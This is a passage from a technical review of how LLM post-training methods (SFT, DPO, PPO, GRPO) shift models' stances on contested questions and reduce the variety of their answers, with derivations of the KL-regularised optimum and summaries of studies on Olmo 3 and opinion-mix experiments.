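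Their account of PPO is also incomplete. They say PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT because the KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, and the model did move more when the penalty was weaker. But PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model 0.36 towards opposition, more than DPO did. One possible reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers the model writes. A WildChat-trained model rarely takes a side, so the reward model gets few opposing answers to reward. An Alpaca-trained model takes sides more often, so PPO has more of these answers to reinforce. If so, the SFT data influence both the stance a model starts with and how easily later training can move it.

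The differences between columns can't be attributed to the algorithms alone either, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. All the preferred responses took the same side, so the experiment can't show how these methods handle conflicting preferences.

### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues used 13 released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which branch from one base model, rather than training their own. The Think line writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

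The researchers removed any written reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers in 15 tasks. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Prompts | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | All 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | All 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
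| Think | PRISM only | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct | PRISM only | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero | PRISM only | – | – | −5 | 95% |

Averaged over all tasks, of the two main lines, Think loses nearly all of its variety during SFT, while Instruct loses a substantial part during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little left to remove from Think. They conclude that the same sequence of methods can have different effects depending on the data.

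That contrast nearly disappears on PRISM, the set of prompts most relevant to values. Both lines lose 78 per cent of the base model's variety, mostly during SFT. By the Vendi score, 16 responses from the base model are equivalent to about 4.6 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished model to about 1.6. Some of this loss may be harmless, because PRISM includes factual prompts, which give a model no reason to vary its answers, and the researchers don't mention removing them.

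The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, resemble the base model in variety partly because they still resemble it in most other ways. They improved much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. When another language model compared their PRISM responses with the base model's, it chose the RL-Zero response 52 to 63 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent for Think and 91 per cent for Instruct. They answered 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Think. Developers who skipped SFT and DPO to keep variety might therefore lose much of this improvement.

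The small recovery during Think's reinforcement learning may also be specific to that model. Khoriaty and colleagues tested four stages of its predecessor, Olmo 2, on general and creative prompts, using their measure, diversity multiplied by coherence. Variety fell at every stage, including the last.

### Few teachers and similar answers

To explain why SFT removes so much variety, Karouzos and colleagues point to the source of the training answers. Think's SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on the output of other models, called teachers, is known as distillation. If two teachers with similar training tend to answer a question in similar ways, a model that fits their text closely will answer in those ways too.

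The Instruct line offers some support for this. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. The 38 per cent loss in the table is therefore the net of a large fall and a partial recovery. In the median task, the broader data restored about 40 per cent of the variety that Think's SFT had removed.

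The recovery was much weaker on questions about values. On PRISM, embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.10 during Think's SFT and rose only to 0.14 with the broader data, recovering about 13 per cent of the loss. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the recovery was 89 per cent. Perhaps the additional teachers differed in how they explained facts but handled contested questions similarly, although the study did not examine their answers.

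The two lines also differ in several ways besides the number of teachers. The Instruct data leave out the reasoning and add examples of using software tools, and they are used to train a model that has already been through one round of SFT. Any of these differences could affect variety, and the two lines also have different DPO data. The researchers say only that the loss "co-varies" with the composition of the data. Their advice to use more than two teachers when variety matters is sensible, but they have not tested the explanation behind it by changing the number of teachers alone.

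### Answers without written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested one rival explanation. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might lead every sample to the same conclusion. If so, switching off the reasoning should restore variety. To do this, they inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which makes the model answer at once.

Turning reasoning off made almost no difference on PRISM. The finished Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the base model, so users can't recover the lost variety this way for prompts like these.

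Variety seems to have partly recovered in summarisation, although the paper says it did not recover on any task. On one set of news articles, switching off reasoning raised the distance from 0.09 to 0.22, not far below the base model's 0.28. Quality also fell sharply. A judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 98 per cent of the time with reasoning on, but only half the time with it off. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of worse summaries. Even so, this result means that the conclusion about PRISM shouldn't be extended to every task.

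### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A fall in variety is welcome if the missing answers were wrong. To test whether they were, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured the distance among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. If post-training only removes errors, the distance among correct responses should hardly change.

The tasks at the two extremes were HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, and IFEval, which asks for text that obeys instructions such as a word limit. On HumanEval, the distance among all responses fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in the finished Instruct model, but among correct responses it fell only from 0.12 to 0.09. Nearly all the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.15 among all responses and from 0.33 to 0.16 among correct ones, so the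 model also lost a good deal of acceptable variety. The researchers estimate that 57 to 64 per cent of the loss in mathematics was lost variety among correct answers.

These results settle part of the disagreement with Lake and colleagues, who had argued that post-training mostly removes unhelpful material. Their claim is nearly true for short programs but mostly false for instructions that many different texts could satisfy. A question about immigration seems closer to the second kind because it has many acceptable answers, but PRISM has no answer key to check this against. The judge strongly preferred the finished models' responses, which suggests that at least some of the material lost from responses to PRISM's questions was poor.

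### Stance and variety together

Bhatia and colleagues' measure and Karouzos and colleagues' can change independently, so a training stage can be important in one study and unimportant in the other. For example, a base model might answer a question about immigration ten times, with four answers in favour, three against and three neutral. After SFT on data like WildChat, all ten answers might set out both sides. The probability of a neutral stance would have risen from 0.3 to 1, and the answers would also be more alike. If DPO then led the model to use the same three arguments for each side every time, variety would fall again, but a stance classifier would detect no drift.

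Stance can also change completely while variety hardly changes, as would happen if DPO on one-sided pairs turned ten similar neutral answers into ten similar answers in favour. A developer who monitored only stance or only variety could miss a large change in the other.

In Olmo 3, the largest changes in values and in variety seem to occur at different stages. *Where do LLM values come from* gave the model queries on which two values compete, had another model judge how strongly each response favoured each value, and ranked the values by how often they won. The ranking changed considerably during Instruct's SFT and during DPO, less during Think's SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found the greatest loss of variety during Think's SFT, which apparently made the model's answers much more alike while changing its ranking of values comparatively little.

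Preference optimisation on a developer's actual data can also shift values. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report that values related to safety became stronger during the Instruct model's SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO fairly well without any training (a rank correlation of 0.74) by comparing the model's internal activity on the preference pairs with a direction for each value. That fits the value-gap explanation, since what the model learns depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. However, a summary from MATS, a research programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, attributes most of the change during DPO to the model refusing requests less often. A model that refuses less may give users more perspectives without favouring a different side.

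Bhatia and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both leave open whether SFT has such a large effect because of how it works or because it comes first. The stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant has the most to change, whichever method it uses. RL-Zero is the only case in which another method comes first, but it rewards narrow skills and never produces a comparable assistant. A fairer test would apply DPO directly to a base model, using pairs that teach it to answer questions, and compare the result with SFT on the preferred responses alone.

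## Why does preference optimisation enlarge majorities?

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another. Preference optimisation can produce a model that gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time, even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. This happens because of the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximise.

### From votes to rewards

Developers usually convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer gets a reward r, and the formula predicts how often people will choose A over B:

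P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing this by the chance that B beats A gives the odds:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = e^(r(A) − r(B))

If 60 per cent of raters choose A, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If 80 per cent choose A, the odds are 4 and the gap is about 1.39. The gap therefore reflects how divided the raters were. In the first case, a model that matched the raters exactly would give A 60 per cent of the time.

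Maximising the average reward discards information about how evenly preferences are split. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, even a 51 to 49 split in favour of answer A gives A a slightly higher reward, so a model gets the highest average by answering A every time.

### The balance between reward and drift

The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this extreme. RLHF maximises

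average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually the model after SFT. With only two possible answers, the best trade-off is easy to find. Moving a little probability from B to A gains r(A) − r(B) in reward for each unit moved. The penalty grows by β × ln(current odds / starting odds) for each unit, which is zero at the start and rises as the model drifts. The model should keep moving until the gain and the cost are equal:

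r(A) − r(B) = β × ln(current odds / starting odds)

Rearranging gives the odds at the optimum:

odds for A = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The same rule covers any number of answers. Each answer's probability at the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Xiao and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the two distributions are identical.

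Combining this with the Bradley-Terry model removes the rewards altogether. If a share p of raters prefers A, then

odds for A = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states an equivalent result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

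### What happens to a 60 per cent majority

If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the trained model's odds of producing A are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 they are about 58, so the model produces A 98 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01 they are about 4 × 10¹⁷, so the model would practically never produce B. The table gives the probability of A for three levels of support.

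| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Preference optimisation can enlarge the leading answer's share even when fewer than half of people choose it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split 20, 15 and 10 among three other policies. If the rewards reproduce those shares, the minimum wage gets more than 99.99 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the leading answer would get about 95 per cent.

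*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests treating the starting model in the formula as a prior belief and the rewards as evidence that updates it. At β = 0.1, the update counts the raters' 1.5-to-1 preference ten times, as if ten independent witnesses had each reported it. That much confidence might be reasonable if A and B were rival claims about a fact. It makes less sense if the 40 per cent weigh liberty and equality differently, because asking more people would not show that they are mistaken.

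The KL penalty gives variety some protection. Slocum and colleagues split it into two terms, both with weight β: one rewards high entropy, and the other rewards text that is likely under the starting model. At β = 0.1, the entropy term has a tenth of the weight needed to preserve the raters' proportions. Raising β to fix this also ties the model more closely to its starting point. Some of the altered objectives discussed later weight the two terms separately.

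### The same optimum in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it leads to the same place. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] plus a constant, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

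where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The expression in square brackets is how far the model has shifted its log-odds towards the preferred response. DPO multiplies this shift by β before comparing it with the raters' choices. At β = 0.1, the model has to shift ten times as far to account for the same 60 per cent.

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates a larger β in DPO with stronger updates. That is correct for the first training steps, whose size grows with β, but a larger β also keeps the final model closer to the starting model.

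The calculation also assumes that the data contain both verdicts, with 60 votes for A and 40 for B. If a dataset records only one vote per pair, A's share is either 100 or 0 per cent, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. Only opposite verdicts on similar pairs, or stopping training early, would limit this.

### Preference collapse and the starting model

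Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and trace it to two causes. A β below 1 produces the sharpening in the table, and a lopsided starting model can distort the result even at β = 1.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 10 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the odds of A after training are 1/9 × 1.5, so the model gives A only 14 per cent of the time, even though most raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1/9 × 58, and the model gives A about 86 per cent of the time. As β falls, training goes from preserving the starting model's majority to enlarging the raters' majority. A β of about 0.16 would match the raters' 60 per cent on this question, but a question with a different starting point would need a different β, so no single value reproduces the raters' views on every question.

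Xiao and colleagues checked how common lopsided starting points are by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OPT (1.3 billion) and comparing the two probabilities. The starting models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a long response is usually far less likely than a short one.

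This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it might seem. A short answer for a policy can be a million times more likely than a long answer against it, even if the model takes each side half the time, because there are many more ways to write a long answer. Pluralism depends on the total probability of each stance. If all answers with the same stance have the same reward, the odds formula applies to stances as well as to single answers. If their rewards differ, at a small β the highest-reward answers get most of the probability, and a stance can become the most likely one because a few of its answers are unusually well written.

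The formula also fits Bhatia and colleagues' value-gap explanation. If two stances receive the same reward, preference optimisation doesn't change the odds between them after SFT, whatever the value of β.

### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum has a single peak under common settings. Even perfect training with unlimited computing power would then give nearly all the probability to one answer or a small group of similar ones.

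This can happen when good answers have slightly different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common choice. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times likelier than one that was equally likely before optimisation. This figure is not directly comparable with the table above because they use a different reward scale, and the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β.

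An imbalance between good answers can also persist when they have exactly the same reward, as in mathematics, where every correct solution scores 1. The exponential terms then cancel, so two correct answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If one was 15 times likelier than the other before training, it will still be 15 times likelier afterwards, whatever the value of β. On a contested question, a reward that scored both sides equally would preserve any imbalance the model got from pre-training and SFT.

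GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a simple task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either "1" or "2", with the same reward for each. They repeated the training at several values of β, and all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one of the two answers. Most settled on "1", which the starting model preferred, but some apparently settled on "2". The optimum cannot explain those runs, because equal rewards should never reverse the starting model's preference, so the training process must have added some narrowing.

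*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could explain why preference optimisation enlarges majorities. A model gets the most training on the answers it already gives most often. Suppose it gives one good answer 50 per cent of the time, another good answer 20 per cent of the time and bad answers the other 30 per cent. Both good answers score 1, which is 0.3 above the average of 0.7. In the paper's equations, the push on each answer is its probability times this advantage, so the first gets 0.15 and the second 0.06. The first answer's lead grows, which gives it an even larger share of the next update, and the cycle repeats.

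Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but their proof covers only training for reward alone, and they accept that a carefully tuned KL penalty can counteract the loop. The loop also slows down as the bad answers disappear, because the advantage shrinks.

### One reward for people who disagree

All of this would happen even if the reward described every rater perfectly. But in practice, developers pool the judgements of people with different values and fit one reward to all of them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this averaging gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that DPO often also assumes uniform preferences.

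The car-free streets example shows how pooling and sharpening combine. A pooled reward reflects residents' overall support for the policy (60 per cent) but not the difference between people without a car (80 per cent in favour) and drivers (40 per cent). With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to answer yes or no, the trained model answers yes to everyone 98 per cent of the time, although most drivers are opposed. Fitting a separate reward to each group would fix the error about drivers, but the model would then answer no to drivers 98 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent of drivers who support the policy would hardly ever get an answer that reflected their view.

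With more than two answers, pooling judgements doesn't always favour the majority. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell define "hidden context" as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's values. They prove that standard preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins.

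Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, for a total of 120 votes. B gets 40 votes against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 140. If raters compare every pair equally often, B gets the highest Bradley-Terry reward. At β = 0.1, a model that started out giving each answer equally often would end up giving B about 95 per cent of the time, although 60 of the 100 raters rank A first.

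B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if developers had never shown C to the raters, A would have won. The outcome depends on which alternatives developers include, even ones that cannot win. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the same result, adds that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, A's supporters could make A win by pretending to like B least.

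### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text that reads as familiar, regardless of what it says. Researchers call this typicality bias. A simple way to model it is to add a bonus to the reward that grows with the answer's probability under the starting model:

r(y) = quality(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here α measures how much raters like familiarity. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

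π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

The starting probability now has an exponent greater than 1, so training exaggerates the starting model's preferences even between answers of equal quality. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. With the same α and a β of 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the split becomes 99/1. This value of α is invented, and the actual size of the effect depends on how strongly real raters favour familiar text.

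Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, would amplify views that people often express in familiar phrases, whether or not most raters hold those views. Raters would mark down an unfamiliar argument even if they agreed with it. A fairer sample of raters would not necessarily remove the bias, because people on both sides of a question may find conventional prose easier to read.

### Answers that remain possible in theory

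*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too for any positive β, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. However, the proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses, so a user who asks the question a few times will almost certainly not see it.

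A non-zero probability may still matter for steerable pluralism. A prompt that asks for the minority view changes the starting probabilities and may also change the rewards, so a view that has vanished from the model's default answers could still be available on request. The formula for the plain question doesn't show whether this happens.

### Training that misses the optimum

A stronger objection is that real training rarely reaches the optimum. Bhatia and colleagues rewarded the same stance in every pair, so the optimum would have given that stance nearly all the probability. But their models moved only part of the way there, and some hardly moved. The formula shows which way training pushes a model, but it is a poor guide to how far a particular run will move it.

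Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can therefore limit the damage, but add that it can't remove the bias, because training still moves the model toward the wrong target. Stopping early also loses some of the quality improvement that developers wanted from training.

Training that misses the optimum can also make a model narrower than the theory predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are either 0 or 1. As β falls towards zero, the ideal model keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case training selects among imperfect approximations.

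Dymetman illustrates the choice with five answers, three of them valid. One candidate model is valid 93 per cent of the time and keeps the valid answers close to their original proportions. Another is valid 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. With a large β, the first model scores higher on the objective because it has drifted less from the original. In this example, the ranking switches at a β of about 0.06, which is within the usual range. Below that, the second model scores higher because its five extra points of validity count for more than its loss of nearly all the variety.

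Most of these results come from proofs, toy problems and tasks with checkable answers. They explain why a model could lose minority views, but they don't measure how much of the narrowing on contested questions is due to the KL-regularised objective. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety on PRISM prompts came during SFT, before preference optimisation began, so the objective cannot have caused that part.

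### Majorities that deserve to win

Some disagreement among raters is error. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, and that much of this is probably noise. Suppose all raters would agree on careful reflection that A is better than B, but each clicks the wrong button a quarter of the time. Two raters would then disagree about 37 per cent of the time. A model that matched their votes would give the worse answer to one user in four. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, training with β = 0.1 would reduce that to about one in 59,000. In this case, sharpening corrects the raters' mistakes, as a majority vote would.

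Raters who make no mistakes but have different values could also produce the same disagreement rate. Votes alone can't distinguish mistakes from different values, and standard training applies one β to both. He et al. similarly criticise DPO for applying the same β to a safety violation and a difference in style. A β that suits questions of fact will suppress minority views on questions of value, and a β that preserves those views will also preserve errors.

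Sharpening can even favour pluralism if raters prefer a balanced answer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a response that explains both sides of a tax proposal to one that argues for it. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave the two responses equally often would learn to give the two-sided one 98 per cent of the time. The model would simulate an opinion poll poorly, but nearly every user would read both cases.

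## Do different training methods treat the same mix of opinions differently?

In theory, SFT reproduces the mix of opinions in its training data, while DPO and reinforcement learning exaggerate it. Testing this fairly requires training models on the same opinions in the same proportions and changing only the method. Bhatia and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and SimPO on value-laden preference pairs, but the preferred responses all took one side, so there was no mix to exaggerate. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO, but uses people's ratings of responses rather than a controlled mix of opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came much closer to a fair test by training models on 11 mixes of opinion with five sequences of methods.

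### Eleven mixtures and five training sequences

Liu and colleagues selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). They trained models on half of each set, rewording each question in 25 ways, which gave between 1,300 and 2,500 examples per set. They held out the other half so they could test the models on both trained ("covered") and held-out ("uncovered") questions.

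Each training method uses the mix of opinions differently. Suppose the mix is 70 per cent Democratic and 30 per cent Republican. In SFT, the model learns to imitate the Democrats' most common answer in 70 per cent of the examples and the Republicans' in the rest. In DPO, every example contains both answers, and the Democratic one is labelled "preferred" 70 per cent of the time. In GRPO, the model gives eight answers to a prompt. The software then picks a party, with a 70 per cent chance of picking the Democrats, and rewards the answers that match that party's.

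The team trained base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Some models received only SFT, and others received SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. SFT always came first because the base models chose the first option listed at least about 95 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mix being tested, and any earlier stages used a 50/50 mix.

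The agreement score compares how many of the model's most likely answers match each group:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Amplification is how much further a model's agreement score is from 0.5 than its training mix is, when both are on the same side of 0.5. If a model matches the Democrats on 90 questions and the Republicans on 10, its agreement score is 0.90. If 70 per cent of its training examples were Democratic, amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The maximum for that mix is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

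### Amplification by training sequence

The table gives amplification on covered questions, calculated from the published figures and expressed in hundredths. Each number is an average over the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes between 10 and 90 per cent. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training sequence | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
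| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, sequence and pair of groups. It was weakest in the two sequences that ended in GRPO. DPO followed by GRPO produced about a third as much amplification as the reverse order. When Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiments with other random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.08. The one-point gap between SFT and SFT with DPO is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while the low scores for DPO followed by GRPO are harder to attribute to chance.

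On questions not covered in training, agreement with a group still rose with that group's share of the training data. Most of the rise came between 30 and 70 per cent, after which agreement levelled off. The shift was usually smaller than the imbalance in the data, so average amplification was negative for every sequence (between −5 and −10). The shift was weakest for education. Perhaps a model can predict Republicans' views on one issue from their views on others more easily than it can for people with a high-school education.

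When Liu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. For the two training sequences that ended in DPO, average amplification was slightly negative. The models still leaned towards whichever group had more examples.

### Amplification without exaggeration

The SFT result is hard to interpret because the agreement score uses only the model's most likely answer. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples for every question give the Democratic answer, and a model learns this split exactly. The Democratic answer is then the most likely one on every question, so agreement is 1 and amplification is 0.30, even though the model has not exaggerated the split. If the researchers randomly assigned the two answers among the 25 versions of each question, a model that reproduced every split perfectly would average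 about 21 points in the table. SFT averaged 15, so its score is not evidence that it departs from the proportions in its data.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the model's full distribution of answers with each group's. Amplification fell, most for SFT, but remained positive. But the check can also show amplification where there is none, because many pairs of groups with different majority answers have similar distributions. If 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans favour a policy, a model that favours it 70 per cent of the time is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so the revised score counts it as completely Democratic.

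Free text provides better evidence of overshooting. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that, after SFT on human feedback on essays, 41.5 per cent of a model's comments contained questions, compared with 27 per cent in the training data. This comparison doesn't depend on picking the most likely option from a list, although asking questions is a matter of style rather than opinion.

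The methods differ more clearly in the models' confidence, which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. With a balanced mix of opinions, confidence on covered questions was below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 means a split of about 79 to 21, 0.7 means about 95 to 5, and 0.9 means about 99 to 1.

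The training sequence with the least amplification therefore produced the model with the most rigid answers. After balanced training, this model agreed with each party on roughly half the questions but nearly always gave the same answer to a given question, so a model can have an agreement score of 0.5 with no distributional pluralism.

One possible reason for DPO's effect on confidence is that the votes were even across the whole dataset but not on each question. An even vote should leave the starting model's odds unchanged, but each question has 25 versions, so one answer always leads by at least 13 to 12. A lead of 15 to 10 is a 60 per cent majority, which can become 98 per cent at the β of 0.1 used here. DPO could be amplifying these accidental majorities, which would cancel out in the overall agreement score.

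### Why GRPO moved the models less

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies less because it learns only from differences among the model's own answers. If all eight answers to a prompt choose the same option, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Eight independent answers all agree about 15 per cent of the time with a 79 to 21 split, and 66 per cent of the time with a 95 to 5 split. After DPO, GRPO therefore has fewer mixed sets of answers to learn from, which would explain why it has so little effect. DPO doesn't have this problem when it comes last, because it trains on both answers in a pair whether or not the model would have given them.

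This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to make the eight answers more varied, for example by raising the sampling temperature, and see whether amplification increases.

The mathematics of GRPO offers some indirect support. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for questions with two answers and a weak KL penalty, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the better-rewarded answer. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their objective should have favoured the majority's answer very strongly. The amplification was probably modest because training stopped well short of the optimum.

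*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found the same ranking in models trained to answer from a supplied text. From the same starting checkpoint, GRPO changed the model's behaviour least, SFT changed it more, and DPO changed it most. The model rarely produced the answer that GRPO would have rewarded. The order of the training stages seems to matter for brand preferences too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that, in three released training pipelines, preferences shifted during DPO and mostly stayed the same during later reinforcement learning, although one model's sampled choices shifted during reinforcement learning instead.

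### Removing a learned preference

In the main experiment, GRPO usually started from a balanced model, so a method that changed the model little would look fair. Changing little is a drawback if the model starts out slanted. Liu and colleagues first trained Llama with SFT on each of the 11 party mixes, producing models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then tried to bring each model to 0.5 by varying the mix in the final stage.

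After a second round of SFT, all 11 models agreed equally with the two parties when the new data were between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic, and so did Qwen3 and OLMo 2.

DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started. A model that had learned only Republican answers still sided with Republicans after DPO on data that were 60 per cent Democratic. It came close to balance at 70 per cent and sided with Democrats at 80 per cent. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found similar persistence with other preferences. After DPO had taught a model to be harmless, a second round that taught it to be helpful reduced its measured preference for harmless responses by only 24 per cent.

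The model that had learned only Republican answers stayed Republican even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic ones. This fits the sampling explanation, since a model that never gives a Democratic answer is never rewarded for one. For less extreme starting points, GRPO restored balance about as well as DPO.

Using both DPO and GRPO after SFT made preferences harder to remove. When DPO came first, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen3 models and 8 of the OLMo 2 models never reached balance under any final mix. When GRPO came first, this was true of 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen3 models and no OLMo 2 models. The effect of the order therefore depends on the model.

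Some of SFT's advantage may come from its learning rate, which was 40 times as high as that of DPO and GRPO. However, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and found that SFT erased more of what a model had learned earlier. They compared it with GRPO without a KL penalty, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They suggest this happens because GRPO reinforces answers the model already gives, while SFT can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever give. When they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, it forgot no more than the other model had. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

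SFT's flexibility has a drawback for developers, because a model that can lose a slant through training on a small balanced dataset can presumably regain one from a small slanted dataset.

### Preferences that look the same but differ in stability

Two models can agree with Democrats equally often and still differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues tested 297 versions of each model with prompts that endorsed the other party's answer or ordered the model to give it. They also altered the models' internal activity and weights.

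The prompts worked best on models whose first SFT stage had been balanced. In Llama, instructions to give the other party's answer succeeded 33 per cent of the time after a balanced first stage, but only 5 to 7 per cent of the time after one that favoured one party. Later stages had little influence on how well the prompts worked.

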